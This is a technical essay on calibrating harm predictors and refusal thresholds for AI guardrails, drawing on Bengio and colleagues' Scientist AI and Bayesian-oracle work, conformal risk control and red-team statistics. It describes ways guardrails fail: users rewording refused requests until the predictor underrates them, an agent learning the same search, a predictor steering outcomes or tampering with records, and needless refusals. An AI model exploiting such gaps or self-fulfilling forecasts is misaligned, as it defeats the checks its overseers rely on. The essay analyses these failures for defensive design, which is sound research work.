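Dawid's advice to modify a miscalibrated system is harder to apply to Scientist AI, because its training has to be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in the loss, the updates or the choice among saved versions may favor a predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers. The aim is to avoid teaching the predictor to steer the world. Training that rewarded accuracy after release could reward a predictor for making its own forecasts come true, like the footballer in LawZero's example who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

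We can compare several ways of using calibration with the wording of the paper.

| Procedure | Does the wording allow it? |
|---|---|
| Choose among saved versions by their calibration error on past records | Yes |
| Correct the outputs with patches fitted to past records | Probably, if the patches stay outside the predictor |
| Add the outcomes of released answers to the dataset for a later training run | Yes, as ordinary records |
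| Choose among saved versions by their errors after release | No |
| Update the running predictor on the outcomes of its own answers | No |

Bengio and colleagues list "calibration metrics on Dₙ" among the acceptable criteria for the scaffold, the software that surrounds the predictor and decides which answers to release. Taken literally, this check is nearly useless, because Dₙ contains only statements that someone has observed to be true. Pₙ is conditioned on those statements, so it assigns each one a probability of 1, and its calibration error on Dₙ is zero however wrong it is about everything else. A useful audit compares the predictions with past records held back from training. This seems to fit the ban, since those outcomes predate the release of any answer. The acceptable criteria also include fixed evaluation suites.

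If the audit finds an error, a patch fitted to past records doesn't reward consequences either. But it conflicts with the requirement that Pₙ be the only minimum of the loss. If Pₙ gives specialist queries a 1% risk and the audit finds 5.5%, training can't target both. The operator could leave Q alone and apply the patch in the scaffold, which may release a number that differs from Q, but the patched numbers may be incoherent. Suppose Q gives a 1% chance that an answer will harm the user and a 1.2% chance that it will harm anyone. If a patch raises only the first figure to 5.5%, the system rates harm to the user as more likely than harm to anyone. Adding the missing records or broadening the prior and then retraining is cleaner, because it changes Pₙ itself.

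Online multicalibration adjusts the forecaster after every outcome, which breaks the ban if the outcomes depend on released predictions. Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing among versions by errors measured after deployment. They allow those outcomes into an enlarged dataset for a later run, although their introduction rejects any loop in which "deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors". The two passages are consistent if outcomes may be used as evidence about the world but not to score the predictor that influenced them. The later dataset should then record which probability the system released, so that the new posterior can reflect what the release caused.

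On this reading, a calibration error calculated from live outcomes is a score, so the predictor's training can't use it. The wording is less clear about whether the scaffold can apply a correction based on those outcomes. Decisions in the scaffold must follow explicit, audited criteria, and the paper's examples include no live outcomes. A correction with one number per group has much less capacity to learn steering than an update to a large network. But the safety theorem covers a system that relies on Q's own estimates of harm, so it wouldn't automatically apply to the corrected system.

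An operator can avoid most of this conflict by recording some predictions without releasing or acting on them, and comparing them with later outcomes. These predictions don't affect the outcomes, so she can use the outcomes to audit and even retrain the predictor without breaking the ban. But she can't use these predictions to prevent harm.

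## What must be calibrated when a system refuses above a harm threshold?

To prevent harm with a world model, an operator needs a rule for deciding which answers to release based on the model's estimates. If the rule is to refuse any answer whose estimated probability of harm is above a threshold, it is enough that the estimates aren't too low on average across the released answers, even if individual estimates are wrong. But this has to hold for each group the operator wants to protect, and when harm is rare, the usual tolerances for calibration error are too loose to ensure it.

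### The worst case over plausible theories

One design assumes the worst instead of relying on calibration. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee in which one member has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows which one. A vote gives the wrong answer if that member is in the minority. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest harm estimate, it can't underestimate the harm.

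In the paper's main rule, the members are theories, ranked by their posterior probability. The guardrail keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction a of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate among the theories it has kept. Suppose three theories remain:

| Posterior probability | Estimated chance of harm | Kept if a = 0.05? | Kept if a = 0.005? |
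|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| 9% | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 60% | No | Yes |

The average estimate, weighted by posterior probability, is 1.14%, so an operator with a limit of 2% would release the answer. The worst-case estimate is 5% or 60%, depending on a, and the operator would block the answer in either case.

If a is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the worst-case estimate never falls below the true probability of harm for any query. The proof uses a bound on the true theory's posterior probability, which has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the guardrail keeps the true theory, because the combined probability in the comparison is at most 1. The observations need not be independent.

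The bound assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior probability above zero. It can also require extreme caution. With 1,024 equally probable theories, a 95% guarantee requires setting *a* below 0.00005, so the guardrail must take into account almost every theory that the data haven't ruled out.

In a toy experiment, an agent chooses among the ten levers of a slot machine and learns from the rewards which ones pay best. If a single reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, a guardrail with the parameter *a* near 0 rejected almost every action, which left few explosions and little reward. When *a* was near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of *a*, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average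 over theories.

The worst case has an advantage when records can fail. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm occurs and another predicts whether someone records it. While the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories. If *a* is small enough, the guardrail keeps both, and it can block a first attempt to tamper with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

### A limit on the rise in log-odds

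The guardrail in the 2026 Scientist AI paper by Bengio and colleagues uses the predictor Q, which approximates the average over theories, to estimate the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more.

Suppose releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from one in a million to one in 100,000. The log-odds rise from about −13.8 to −11.5, an increase of 2.3. With α = 2, the system withholds the answer, although harm would remain very unlikely. Yet it releases an answer that raises the probability from 1% to 2%, which increases the log-odds by only 0.7, or even from 30% to 70%, which increases them by 1.7. The rule limits the factor by which an answer can multiply the odds of harm (about 7.4 when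 α = 2) but sets no limit on the resulting probability. An operator who also wants to limit that probability needs a smaller α or a separate cap.

To keep the log-odds finite, the paper's method replaces any probability below some small ε with ε. The guardrail therefore can't detect increases in risk that stay below ε. If ε is one in 10,000, both probabilities in the first example become one in 10,000, and the increase is lost.

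This rule depends on an accurate ratio between the estimated risks after release and after withholding. If the model understates both risks by a factor of five, the errors nearly cancel. If it understates only the risk after release by a factor of ten, the increase of 2.3 disappears. The ratio is also hard to audit because each query shows the outcome of only one action, releasing or withholding.

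### What a plain threshold needs

A simpler rule releases an answer if its predicted probability of harm is below a threshold τ. The harm rate in the released set is then

E[y | f(x) < τ] = E[f(x) | f(x) < τ] + E[y − f(x) | f(x) < τ].

The first term on the right is the average prediction for released answers, which is below τ because each of those predictions is below τ. The second term is the bias on the released set. If the bias is zero or negative, the harm rate is below τ. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) uses this identity to explain why a threshold on miscalibrated scores can fail.

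This is decision calibration with two actions, releasing an answer or withholding it. Safety requires calibration only on the released answers, because the predictions for withheld answers don't enter the formula. Errors on individual released answers don't affect the overall rate as long as they cancel.

An operator who hasn't settled on τ can ask for the same condition at every threshold. V-calibration error, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced along with U-calibration, comes close to measuring this. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) rewrites it in terms of counts. For predictions below a threshold, the excess is the number of events minus the threshold times the number of predictions. For predictions above it, the excess is the threshold times the number of predictions minus the number of events. The V-calibration error is twice the largest excess at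 any threshold. The number of harms in the released set therefore exceeds τ times the number of released answers by at most half the V-calibration error.

Real scores often fail even this modest requirement. Messoudi and Mansar tested models that return a score instead of text on six tasks, such as blocking harmful prompts and discarding irrelevant documents. They set the threshold equal to the highest acceptable error rate, as one could with calibrated scores. The actual error rate exceeded the limit in 42% of the settings in which the rule released or discarded anything. Low limits were the hardest to meet. The rule broke a 5% limit in 68% of settings and a 50% limit in only 9%. In the worst case, the limit was 5% and the error rate was 78%.

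### The released answers in each group

With τ = 2%, a system using the predictor that assigns a 1% risk to all 100,000 queries answers every query. The overall harm rate is 1%, well below the limit. But the 10,000 specialist answers lead to 550 harms, a rate of 5.5%. Staying below the limit for those answers would mean fewer than 200 harms.

To protect specialist users, the operator needs the same condition on their part of the released set: among specialist queries with a prediction below 2%, the predictions must not be too low on average. In general, the condition must hold for every group S that she wants to protect:

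E[y − f(x) | x is in S and f(x) < τ] ≤ 0.

This requires one auditor per group to select the group's released answers. Full multicalibration would also check each predicted value separately. Multiaccuracy would not be enough. The predictor that assigned 1% to half the specialist queries and 10% to the other half was multiaccurate, but its predictions for the released half were too low.

An overall threshold can be far too risky for a difficult group. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) shows this for gallbladder removal, in which surgeons should confirm a particular view of the anatomy before cutting. It studies AI that judges from video whether the surgeon has reached this view, and it examines separately the videos on which experts disagree. A threshold chosen using all the videos broke the risk limit for the disputed ones in essentially every calibration. When the researchers left out all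 the videos from one equipment vendor or country while choosing the threshold, the standard threshold wrongly confirmed about 21% of the disputed cases from the missing source. Group-by-group calibration reduced this to between 7% and 10%.

### Why an additive tolerance is too loose

With a tolerance of γ, multicalibration limits the bias on a set of cases only to γ divided by the set's share of all cases. Let s be the share of cases that are both in group S and released. Adding the average prediction, which is below τ, gives

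harm rate in the group's released set < τ + γ/s.

Even when γ is 0.01, the 2% limit on the harm rate rises to 12% for a group whose released answers make up 10% of all cases. If they make up 1%, the limit rises to 102%, which has no effect because a rate cannot exceed 100%. To keep the harm rate to at most 2.5%, γ would have to be 0.0005 for the larger group and 0.00005 for the smaller one.

A relative tolerance works better. For example, the operator could require that harms in each group's released set be at most 1.25 times the number the predictions imply. This keeps the harm rate below 1.25 × 2% = 2.5%, however small the group. The constant 1% predictor fails this test because specialist harms are 5.5 times the number implied. A relative tolerance also suits the log-odds guardrail, because underestimating a small risk by a given factor shifts its log-odds by about the same amount whatever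 the risk (about 0.22 for a factor of 1.25). The test still needs a minimum group size, because chance alone can double the count when the predictions imply only one or two harms.

The tolerance should also be one-sided. Ordinary calibration error penalizes predicting 3% when the true risk is 1% as much as predicting 1% when the true risk is 3%, but only the second error can let dangerous answers through. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) argues for tests that reject a forecaster for overconfidence but not for excessive caution. It also recommends an explicit allowance for small errors, because with enough data an exact test would reject any real model, even one whose error is too small to matter.

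Two details of his proposal need changing for rare harms. His typical allowances, 0.01 to 0.05, are additive, and the larger one is more than twice a threshold of 2%. His one-sided test also concerns forecasts of quantities, such as temperature or a robot's position, and checks whether the stated ranges are too narrow. By design, it passes forecasts that are wrong on average if their ranges are wide enough. A test for probabilities of harm must catch forecasts that are too low on average.

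### Leaving a margin

An operator who expects some prediction error can set a threshold stricter than the target harm rate τ. If the actual harm rate among each group's released answers is at most k times the predicted rate, releasing only answers with predicted harm below τ/k keeps each group's actual rate below τ. For τ = 2% and k = 1.25, the stricter threshold is 1.6%.

Bengio and colleagues propose a similar margin in the 2026 paper. If Q is within 0.5 percentage points of the posterior, releasing answers only when Q is below 1.5% ensures the posterior is below 2%. The margin covers only Q's error in approximating the posterior, not the posterior's own errors.

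A margin causes more refusals when more cases fall within it. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) studies classifiers that may decline to decide. Under certain conditions, lowering the error rates by a small amount t reduces the share of cases decided by at most an amount proportional to t. The main condition is that a small shift of the thresholds reduces every error rate that is at its limit. The reduction can be much larger where predictions cluster. For example, if the model gives 30% of queries a risk of exactly 1.9%, lowering the threshold from 2% to 1.8% withholds all of them.

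### Errors that cross the threshold

A prediction leads to the wrong decision only if it falls on one side of τ and the true risk falls on the other. With τ = 2%, predicting 0.01% for a true risk of 0.1% is a tenfold error, but the system still rightly releases the answer. Predicting 1.9% for a true risk of 2.5% is a much smaller relative error, but it releases an answer that the system should withhold. A small error can change the decision only when the true risk is near τ, while a large enough error can change it at any level of risk. When Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) audited image generators for prohibited content in *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, they found that correcting the probabilities could change the resulting action near a policy boundary.

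In an extreme case, tiny changes to the predictions can make the refusal rule fail. Suppose 2% of queries are certain to cause harm and the rest are harmless. A predictor assigns a harm probability of 1.99% to the harmful queries and 2.01% to the harmless ones. Its smooth calibration error is tiny, because moving every prediction by 0.01 percentage points, to 2%, would make it perfectly calibrated. But a system that refuses above τ = 2% would release only the harmful answers.

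Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, use a similar example to motivate a measure called cutoff calibration error. It is the largest value, over all intervals I of predictions, of

|E[(y − f(x)) · 1{f(x) is in I}]|.

The released set is one of these intervals, from 0 to τ. If the cutoff calibration error is at most Δ, the bias on the released set is at most Δ divided by that set's share of cases. In the extreme example, the released set contains 2% of cases and has a bias of about 98 percentage points, so the cutoff calibration error is about 0.02.

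Expected calibration error (ECE) is stricter because it counts errors that cancel within the released set. The predictor whose 100 values are alternately one percentage point too high and too low has an ECE of 0.01 but a cutoff calibration error of only 0.0001. ECE also includes errors far above the threshold. In one of Messoudi and Mansar's tasks, a small model had to discard irrelevant documents. Fine-tuning raised its ECE from 0.051 to 0.160. With a threshold of 15%, the better-calibrated original discarded nothing, while the fine-tuned version discarded 55% of the irrelevant documents, and 16.7% of what it discarded was relevant.

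Suppose an operator loses τ for withholding a harmless answer and 1 − τ for releasing a harmful one. Rossellini and colleagues also prove that if the cutoff calibration error is Δ, no order-preserving correction of the predictions can lower her average loss by more than 2Δ. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) extends the idea to outcomes with many classes, using intervals of predicted utility instead of probability.

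Another advantage is that we can estimate the cutoff calibration error from data without assumptions about how the predictions relate to the outcomes. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) explains that no method can do this reliably for ECE. The estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n cases, but the proven bound on it is loose. With a million cases and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.022, which is larger than a harm threshold of 2%.

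Cutoff calibration error still has the two weaknesses of an overall additive measure. It is zero for the constant 1% predictor, so the operator has to compute it within each group. And at τ = 2%, withholding every answer loses at most 0.02 per query, so a guarantee with 2Δ = 0.02 is nearly useless.

### The cost of needless refusals

A predictor that assigns every query a 100% risk passes any one-sided test, but the system then never answers. The operator therefore needs to measure what the guardrail withholds as well as what it releases.

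*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for a question chosen by the developer, as a filter on 970 prompts for a small language model. Blocking prompts that Jev rated at least 50% likely to be harmful reduced the share of harmful prompts answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 1.2% to 10.8%. For example, the system refused to answer "What is suicide?" because Jev gave it a score of 59%.

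If 1% of real traffic were harmful and these rates applied, the filter would refuse about 13 harmless prompts for each harmful one. The true figure is probably lower, because the harmless test prompts come from a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried blocking only prompts above 90%, passing those below 30%, and having Jev check the language model's answers to the rest. Needless refusals fell to 4.0%, but the share of harmful prompts answered rose to 5.6%. Checking the answer can show that a question with an alarming word in it is harmless, but six of the 13 answers that Jev blocked were safe.

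The choice of τ implies how many answers an operator is willing to withhold to prevent one harm. At a threshold of 2%, that is up to 50 answers, 49 of them harmless. Overestimates can make the actual number much higher. Suppose the predictor gives routine queries a 3% risk instead of the correct 0.5%. The system then withholds 90,000 routine answers to prevent 450 harms, or 200 answers per harm. To rule this out, the operator needs the reverse condition on the withheld set, which is that the predictions there aren't too high on average. The harm rate among withheld answers is then at least τ.

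Worst-case guardrails are particularly prone to needless refusals, because a simple theory that fits all the data may still classify harmless actions as harmful. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues left open how to limit these refusals, but suggested that a mentor could demonstrate safe behavior.

Refusing can also cause harm. If someone asks how to treat a poisoning, a refusal may be more dangerous than an imperfect answer. The 2026 guardrail assumes that withholding is the conservative option, and Bengio and colleagues say that other cases need a separate analysis. A plain threshold has the same problem because it depends only on the risk of releasing the answer.

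### From one answer to many

Even with perfect predictions, limiting the risk of each answer doesn't limit total harm. In the gambling experiment, one guardrail used the true probability of harm for every action and blocked any action above 10%, but explosions were still common. If an agent takes 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

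The same problem arises when an AI agent takes several steps to complete a task. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) combines the risks of the steps with the formula 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…, which gives a total between the largest single risk and the sum of all the risks. Several moderate risks can therefore produce a dangerous total. The total always stays within the overall limit if the sum does, so an agent with 25 steps and a 5% limit can allow a risk of 0.2% per step.

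Calibration on the released set lets the operator keep a running total of expected harms. If the predictions for released answers are unbiased, their sum is the expected number of harms so far, even if the harms are related. With the corrected predictor, each routine answer carries a 0.5% risk, well below the 2% threshold, but 90,000 of them add up to 450 expected harms. An operator willing to accept only 100 would have to stop after 20,000 routine answers. A one-sided standard is enough to keep the total from being too low, but it allows overestimates, which would make the operator stop too early.

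Increases in log-odds can also accumulate when each one is within the limit. Suppose α = 0.6 and each release raises the log-odds of the same harm by 0.5, starting from where the previous release left them. The guardrail allows every release. The odds grow by a factor of about 148 after 10 releases and about 22,000 after 20. A risk that started at one in a million is then about 2%. Giving the predictor the history of earlier answers doesn't by itself solve the problem, because the history also raises the estimated risk if the next answer is withheld, and the guardrail measures the next increase from that estimate.

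For this reason, the 2026 paper sets a separate limit, A_safe, on the total increase in log-odds compared with a system that never answers. Bengio and colleagues state that meeting α on every query doesn't guarantee meeting A_safe, even when Q equals the posterior, and that the link between the two has to be established separately for a real system. They suggest dividing the overall allowance among a limited number of releases, either equally or with a running budget.

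Users can also reword a refused request until the predictor underestimates its risk. Suppose one in 20 rewordings of a dangerous request gets a prediction below τ. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, a user who tries 50 rewordings has about a 92% chance of finding one that works. The released set then contains the underestimated requests that users found by searching. An agent that proposes actions could learn to search in the same way, which is one of the open problems in the 2024 paper. The operator can treat queries that follow a refusal as a separate group and require the predictions for their released answers to be high enough too.

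## Can a harm threshold be checked from data?

An operator can check a harm threshold by releasing answers and counting the harms that follow, but when harm is rare this takes a great many answers. Counting can't show whether a blocked answer would have led to harm, and a count based on today's queries may not predict future harm once users learn which queries get through.

### How many clean releases?

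Suppose an operator makes n independent releases and none leads to harm. If the true harm rate were p, the chance of seeing no harm would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models. The largest of the eight test suites it reviews had 2,100 prompts, too few to support a limit of 0.1%.

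| Highest acceptable harm rate | Clean releases needed for one group | Clean releases needed in each of 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 10 million |

The last column is higher because, when many groups are tested, some will pass by luck. If 1,000 groups had harm rates just above the limit, about 50 of them would pass a test at 95% confidence. To be 95% confident about all the groups at once, the operator can allow each one a 0.005% chance of passing wrongly, which raises the factor from 3 to about 10. The factor grows slowly, reaching only 21 for 63 million groups, but collecting enough releases from a small group takes a long time. With a 0.1% limit, testing a group that makes up one in 1,000 queries takes about 10 million queries of ordinary traffic.

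A safe system can easily fail this test. If its true harm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 releases without a harm. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the operator needs about 19,000 releases and a rule that allows up to 12 harms.

Related queries also provide less information than independent ones. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to handle them alike. By the standard correction that Kaur describes, if each template yields 25 prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.1, then 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. Unnoticed harms weaken the bound too. If the operator learns of only a fifth of the harms, then observing none bounds the actual rate only below about 15/n.

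An operator can't determine from statistics alone which limit to choose. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats the acceptable failure rate as a normative decision, like a speed limit, and cites aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, checking that target directly would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses kinds of failure that operators have never seen. It bases the decision to release a system on the remaining probability of such a failure.

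### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

The rule of three applies to a threshold that the operator fixed in advance. If she tries many thresholds on the same data and keeps the most permissive one that looks safe, she may pick one that was merely lucky. Selection-conditioned risk control allows for this. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a version for language models, similar to the earlier *COIN* (2025). Applied to harm, it has four steps:

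1. Before looking at any outcomes, fix a list of K candidate thresholds, a limit α on the harm rate, and a small probability of failure δ.
2. Take held-out cases with known outcomes. For each threshold, count the cases that the system would release and the harms among them.
3. From these counts, calculate an upper confidence bound on the harm rate that has at most a δ/K chance of being too low.
4. Use the highest threshold whose bound is at most α. If there is none, release nothing.

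The chance that any of the K bounds is too low is at most K × δ/K = δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method either releases nothing or picks a threshold with a harm rate of at most α.

The method can find a useful threshold even with uncalibrated predictions, as long as they rank cases well. But the guarantee covers only the average harm rate over all released answers. With α = 2%, the method would release every answer under the constant 1% predictor, because 100 harms in 10,000 held-out queries give an upper bound of about 1.2% on the harm rate. To protect each group, the operator has to run the method on each one and divide δ among the groups as well.

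Dong and Shinnou tested seven language models, counting wrong answers instead of harms. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-7B got 21.2% of the questions wrong when it answered all of them. With a 10% limit, it answered 76.6% of the questions and got 9.2% of those wrong, on average over 100 random splits of the data. With a 5% limit, it answered 57.2% and got 4.3% of those wrong. The experiments were less strict than the theorem because they treated every observed score as a candidate threshold without dividing δ among the candidates.

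Kotte (2026) explains in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that if a model's overall error rate μ is above the limit α, any method has to withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the answers. For Qwen2.5-7B with the 10% limit, this minimum is 12%, and the method withheld 23%. The gap was much wider in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), where Gemma-3-4B got 22.3% of a set of science questions wrong. Meeting a 10% limit required withholding about 71% of its answers, although the minimum was 14%. A better ranking of right and wrong answers would narrow the gap.

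### When only lucky runs pass

The guarantee covers all runs of the procedure, including those that release nothing. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, give an example of why this matters. The error limit is 20%, but the model gets 40% of its answers wrong, and its uncertainty scores are unrelated to its errors. The only candidate threshold releases everything, so its error rate is also 40%. The procedure certifies this threshold only if all 20 test answers are correct, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the error rate. That happens in about one run in 27,000, and the procedure abstains in all the others.

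The 95% guarantee holds easily because the procedure almost never releases anything. But whenever it does, 40% of its answers are wrong, twice the limit. In a milder case, Dong and Shinnou's method, with a 5% limit, found a threshold for the model Vicuna-13B in only 14 of 100 splits, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%.

Let r be the average share of answers released, counting runs that release nothing. The error rate among all released answers is then at most

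α + (1 − α) · δ/r.

For a limit of 2% and r = 0.9, this is 7.4% when δ = 5% but only 2.1% when δ = 0.1%. The stricter δ raises the factor in the rule of three from 3 to about 7, so the test needs only a little over twice as many samples. The stricter δ also helps an operator who tests many versions of a model. If 20 versions all have harm rates just above the limit and she tests each on fresh data at δ = 5%, at least one will pass with probability of about 64%.

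In *LEC*, Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) proposed a less cautious rule that doesn't use confidence bounds. It picks the highest threshold at which the number of errors is at least one below α times the number of releases. They claimed that this keeps the average error rate within the limit. Wang, Ye and colleagues, some of whom had worked on *LEC*, refuted the claim by calculating the exact error rate for a case with 25 held-out answers. It was 20.8%, above the 20% limit.

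### Blocked answers have no outcome

The procedures above need the outcome of every held-out case, but an operator sees outcomes only for the answers she releases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the name to work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Medical researchers had already studied a similar problem called verification bias, where doctors give the definitive test for a disease to only some patients.

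The operator can still check her current threshold or a lower one, because she sees the outcomes of all the answers it would release, but she can't check a higher one. Suppose she withholds all 10,000 specialist answers and releases 90,000 routine ones, which lead to 450 harms. From these counts alone, the harm rate if she had released everything could be anywhere from 0.45% to 10.45%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) narrows such a range to a single value by assuming that withheld cases resemble released ones with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case has some chance of release. A strict threshold violates the second assumption because it withholds every case above it.

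Missing outcomes also make some errors permanent. When the predictor overestimates a risk, the system blocks the answers, so the operator never gets the data that would correct the estimate. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) points out that such a system censors its own training data. The operator can detect underestimates because the system releases those answers and the resulting harms can be observed.

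Kotte also proves that if the population can change in any way and outcomes arrive only for released answers, no rule that ever releases an answer can guarantee to stay within the limit. In experiments, Kotte chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. The thresholds broke a 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases, and adjusting them with feedback on released answers didn't reduce that number. A monitor that also received the outcomes of withheld answers never broke the limit.

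A guardrail that compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of refusing is even harder to check, because we see the result of only one of these choices for each query. If a user gets an answer about a drug and later takes an overdose, the records can't show whether a refusal would have prevented it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never come about. A later test can reveal whether an untested patient has a disease, but when a guardrail blocks an answer, the effects of releasing it never occur and so can't be observed later.

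If the operator chose at random which queries to answer, it could compare average harm rates with and without answers, but this takes even more data than bounding one rate. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 0.5% requires about 3,700 trials in each group. If both rates were 1,000 times lower, each group would need about 3.7 million.

### Proxies, simulations and safe releases

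An expert's judgment of what would have happened can substitute for a missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such judgments for cardiac-arrest patients whose treatment left it unknown whether they could have recovered. It evaluates predictions for these patients separately from predictions for patients whose outcomes are known. Errors in a substitute matter more when harm is rare. If 0.1% of answers are harmful, and experts flag all of those but also 1% of the harmless ones, about ten of every eleven flags are false.

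An operator can also simulate the consequences of an answer, but she needs a simulator separate from the predictor she is testing, because a predictor would always pass a test against outcomes it simulated itself. The separate simulator also needs to be checked against real outcomes.

Another option is to release answers under safe conditions. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *I-CALM* to test whether language models abstain on the right questions. After each abstention, they made the model give its best guess and compared that guess with the known answer, so no user had to rely on it. This works for factual questions because an answer is right or wrong whoever reads it, but whether an answer causes harm often depends on the reader. Also, the safer the conditions are, the less they resemble ordinary release. For example, if expert reviewers check every specialist answer in a trial,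 specialist queries could look as safe as routine ones.

When harms are mild, the operator can estimate how many blocked answers would cause harm by releasing a small random share of them to ordinary users. If she released 1% of the 10,000 specialist answers, she would expect five or six harms. Multiplying by 100 would give an estimate of about 550 harms for the whole group, with a standard error of about 230. This method is unsuitable for severe harms because it exposes users to the harms that blocking is meant to prevent.

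She can also have people check decisions before they take effect. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) notes that random audits can guarantee any error limit, but with a 2% limit, people would have to check 98% of decisions. The paper therefore uses the system's confidence to decide which cases to check.

### Users who search for mistakes

Kaur points out that a clean test on one mix of queries puts no upper bound on the harm rate for another mix. All the harm could come from a kind of query that is almost absent from the test but common in use. Users can cause this shift by searching for queries whose harm the model underestimates.

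Suppose every specialist query carries a 5.5% risk. The predictor assigns 1% to one wording in 20 and about 5.7% to the others, so its average for specialist queries is correct. The system releases answers with a predicted risk below 2%. The table compares what happens before and after every refused user learns to reword their query until they get an answer.

| Among 10,000 specialist users | Before rewording | After rewording |
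|---|---|---|
| Answers released | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harms implied by the predictions | 5 | 100 |
| Harms that follow | About 28 | 550 |

The predictor is the same in both columns. Before the search, the underrated queries make up 0.5% of all traffic, so their bias of 4.5 percentage points contributes about 0.0002 to the multicalibration error, well within a tolerance of 0.001. After the search, they make up 10% of the queries that get through, and the same bias contributes 0.0045.

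Multicalibration therefore helps only if the audited class includes the group that users find, here specialist queries with low predictions. The tolerance must also be small enough for the group's original size. Here, γ must be at most 0.00005 to keep the bias within one percentage point. The audit would still miss a trick that no auditor in the class can detect, such as an unusual way of encoding text.

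Users can move on to another weakness each time the operator patches a group. The proof that patching stops within 1/γ² rounds doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a fixed population. Online multicalibration drops that assumption, but it needs outcomes that the operator doesn't have for blocked queries. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when a threshold hides some outcomes and also changes how people behave, training only on accepted cases can optimize the wrong objective.

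The operator can hire people to search for weaknesses before users do, a practice called red teaming, and add the groups they find to the audited class. Kaur warns against counting each prompt as a separate trial, since an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run only one trial.

That one trial can still provide a lot of evidence. Suppose a red-team campaign would find a harmful answer in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that shifting the odds as much toward a harm rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% would take about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list, all without a harmful answer. The 90% and 10% are illustrative. To measure the 90% figure for a real campaign, testers need a model they already know is unsafe. A campaign that finds nothing also gives little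 assurance against users who have more time or use methods the testers didn't try.
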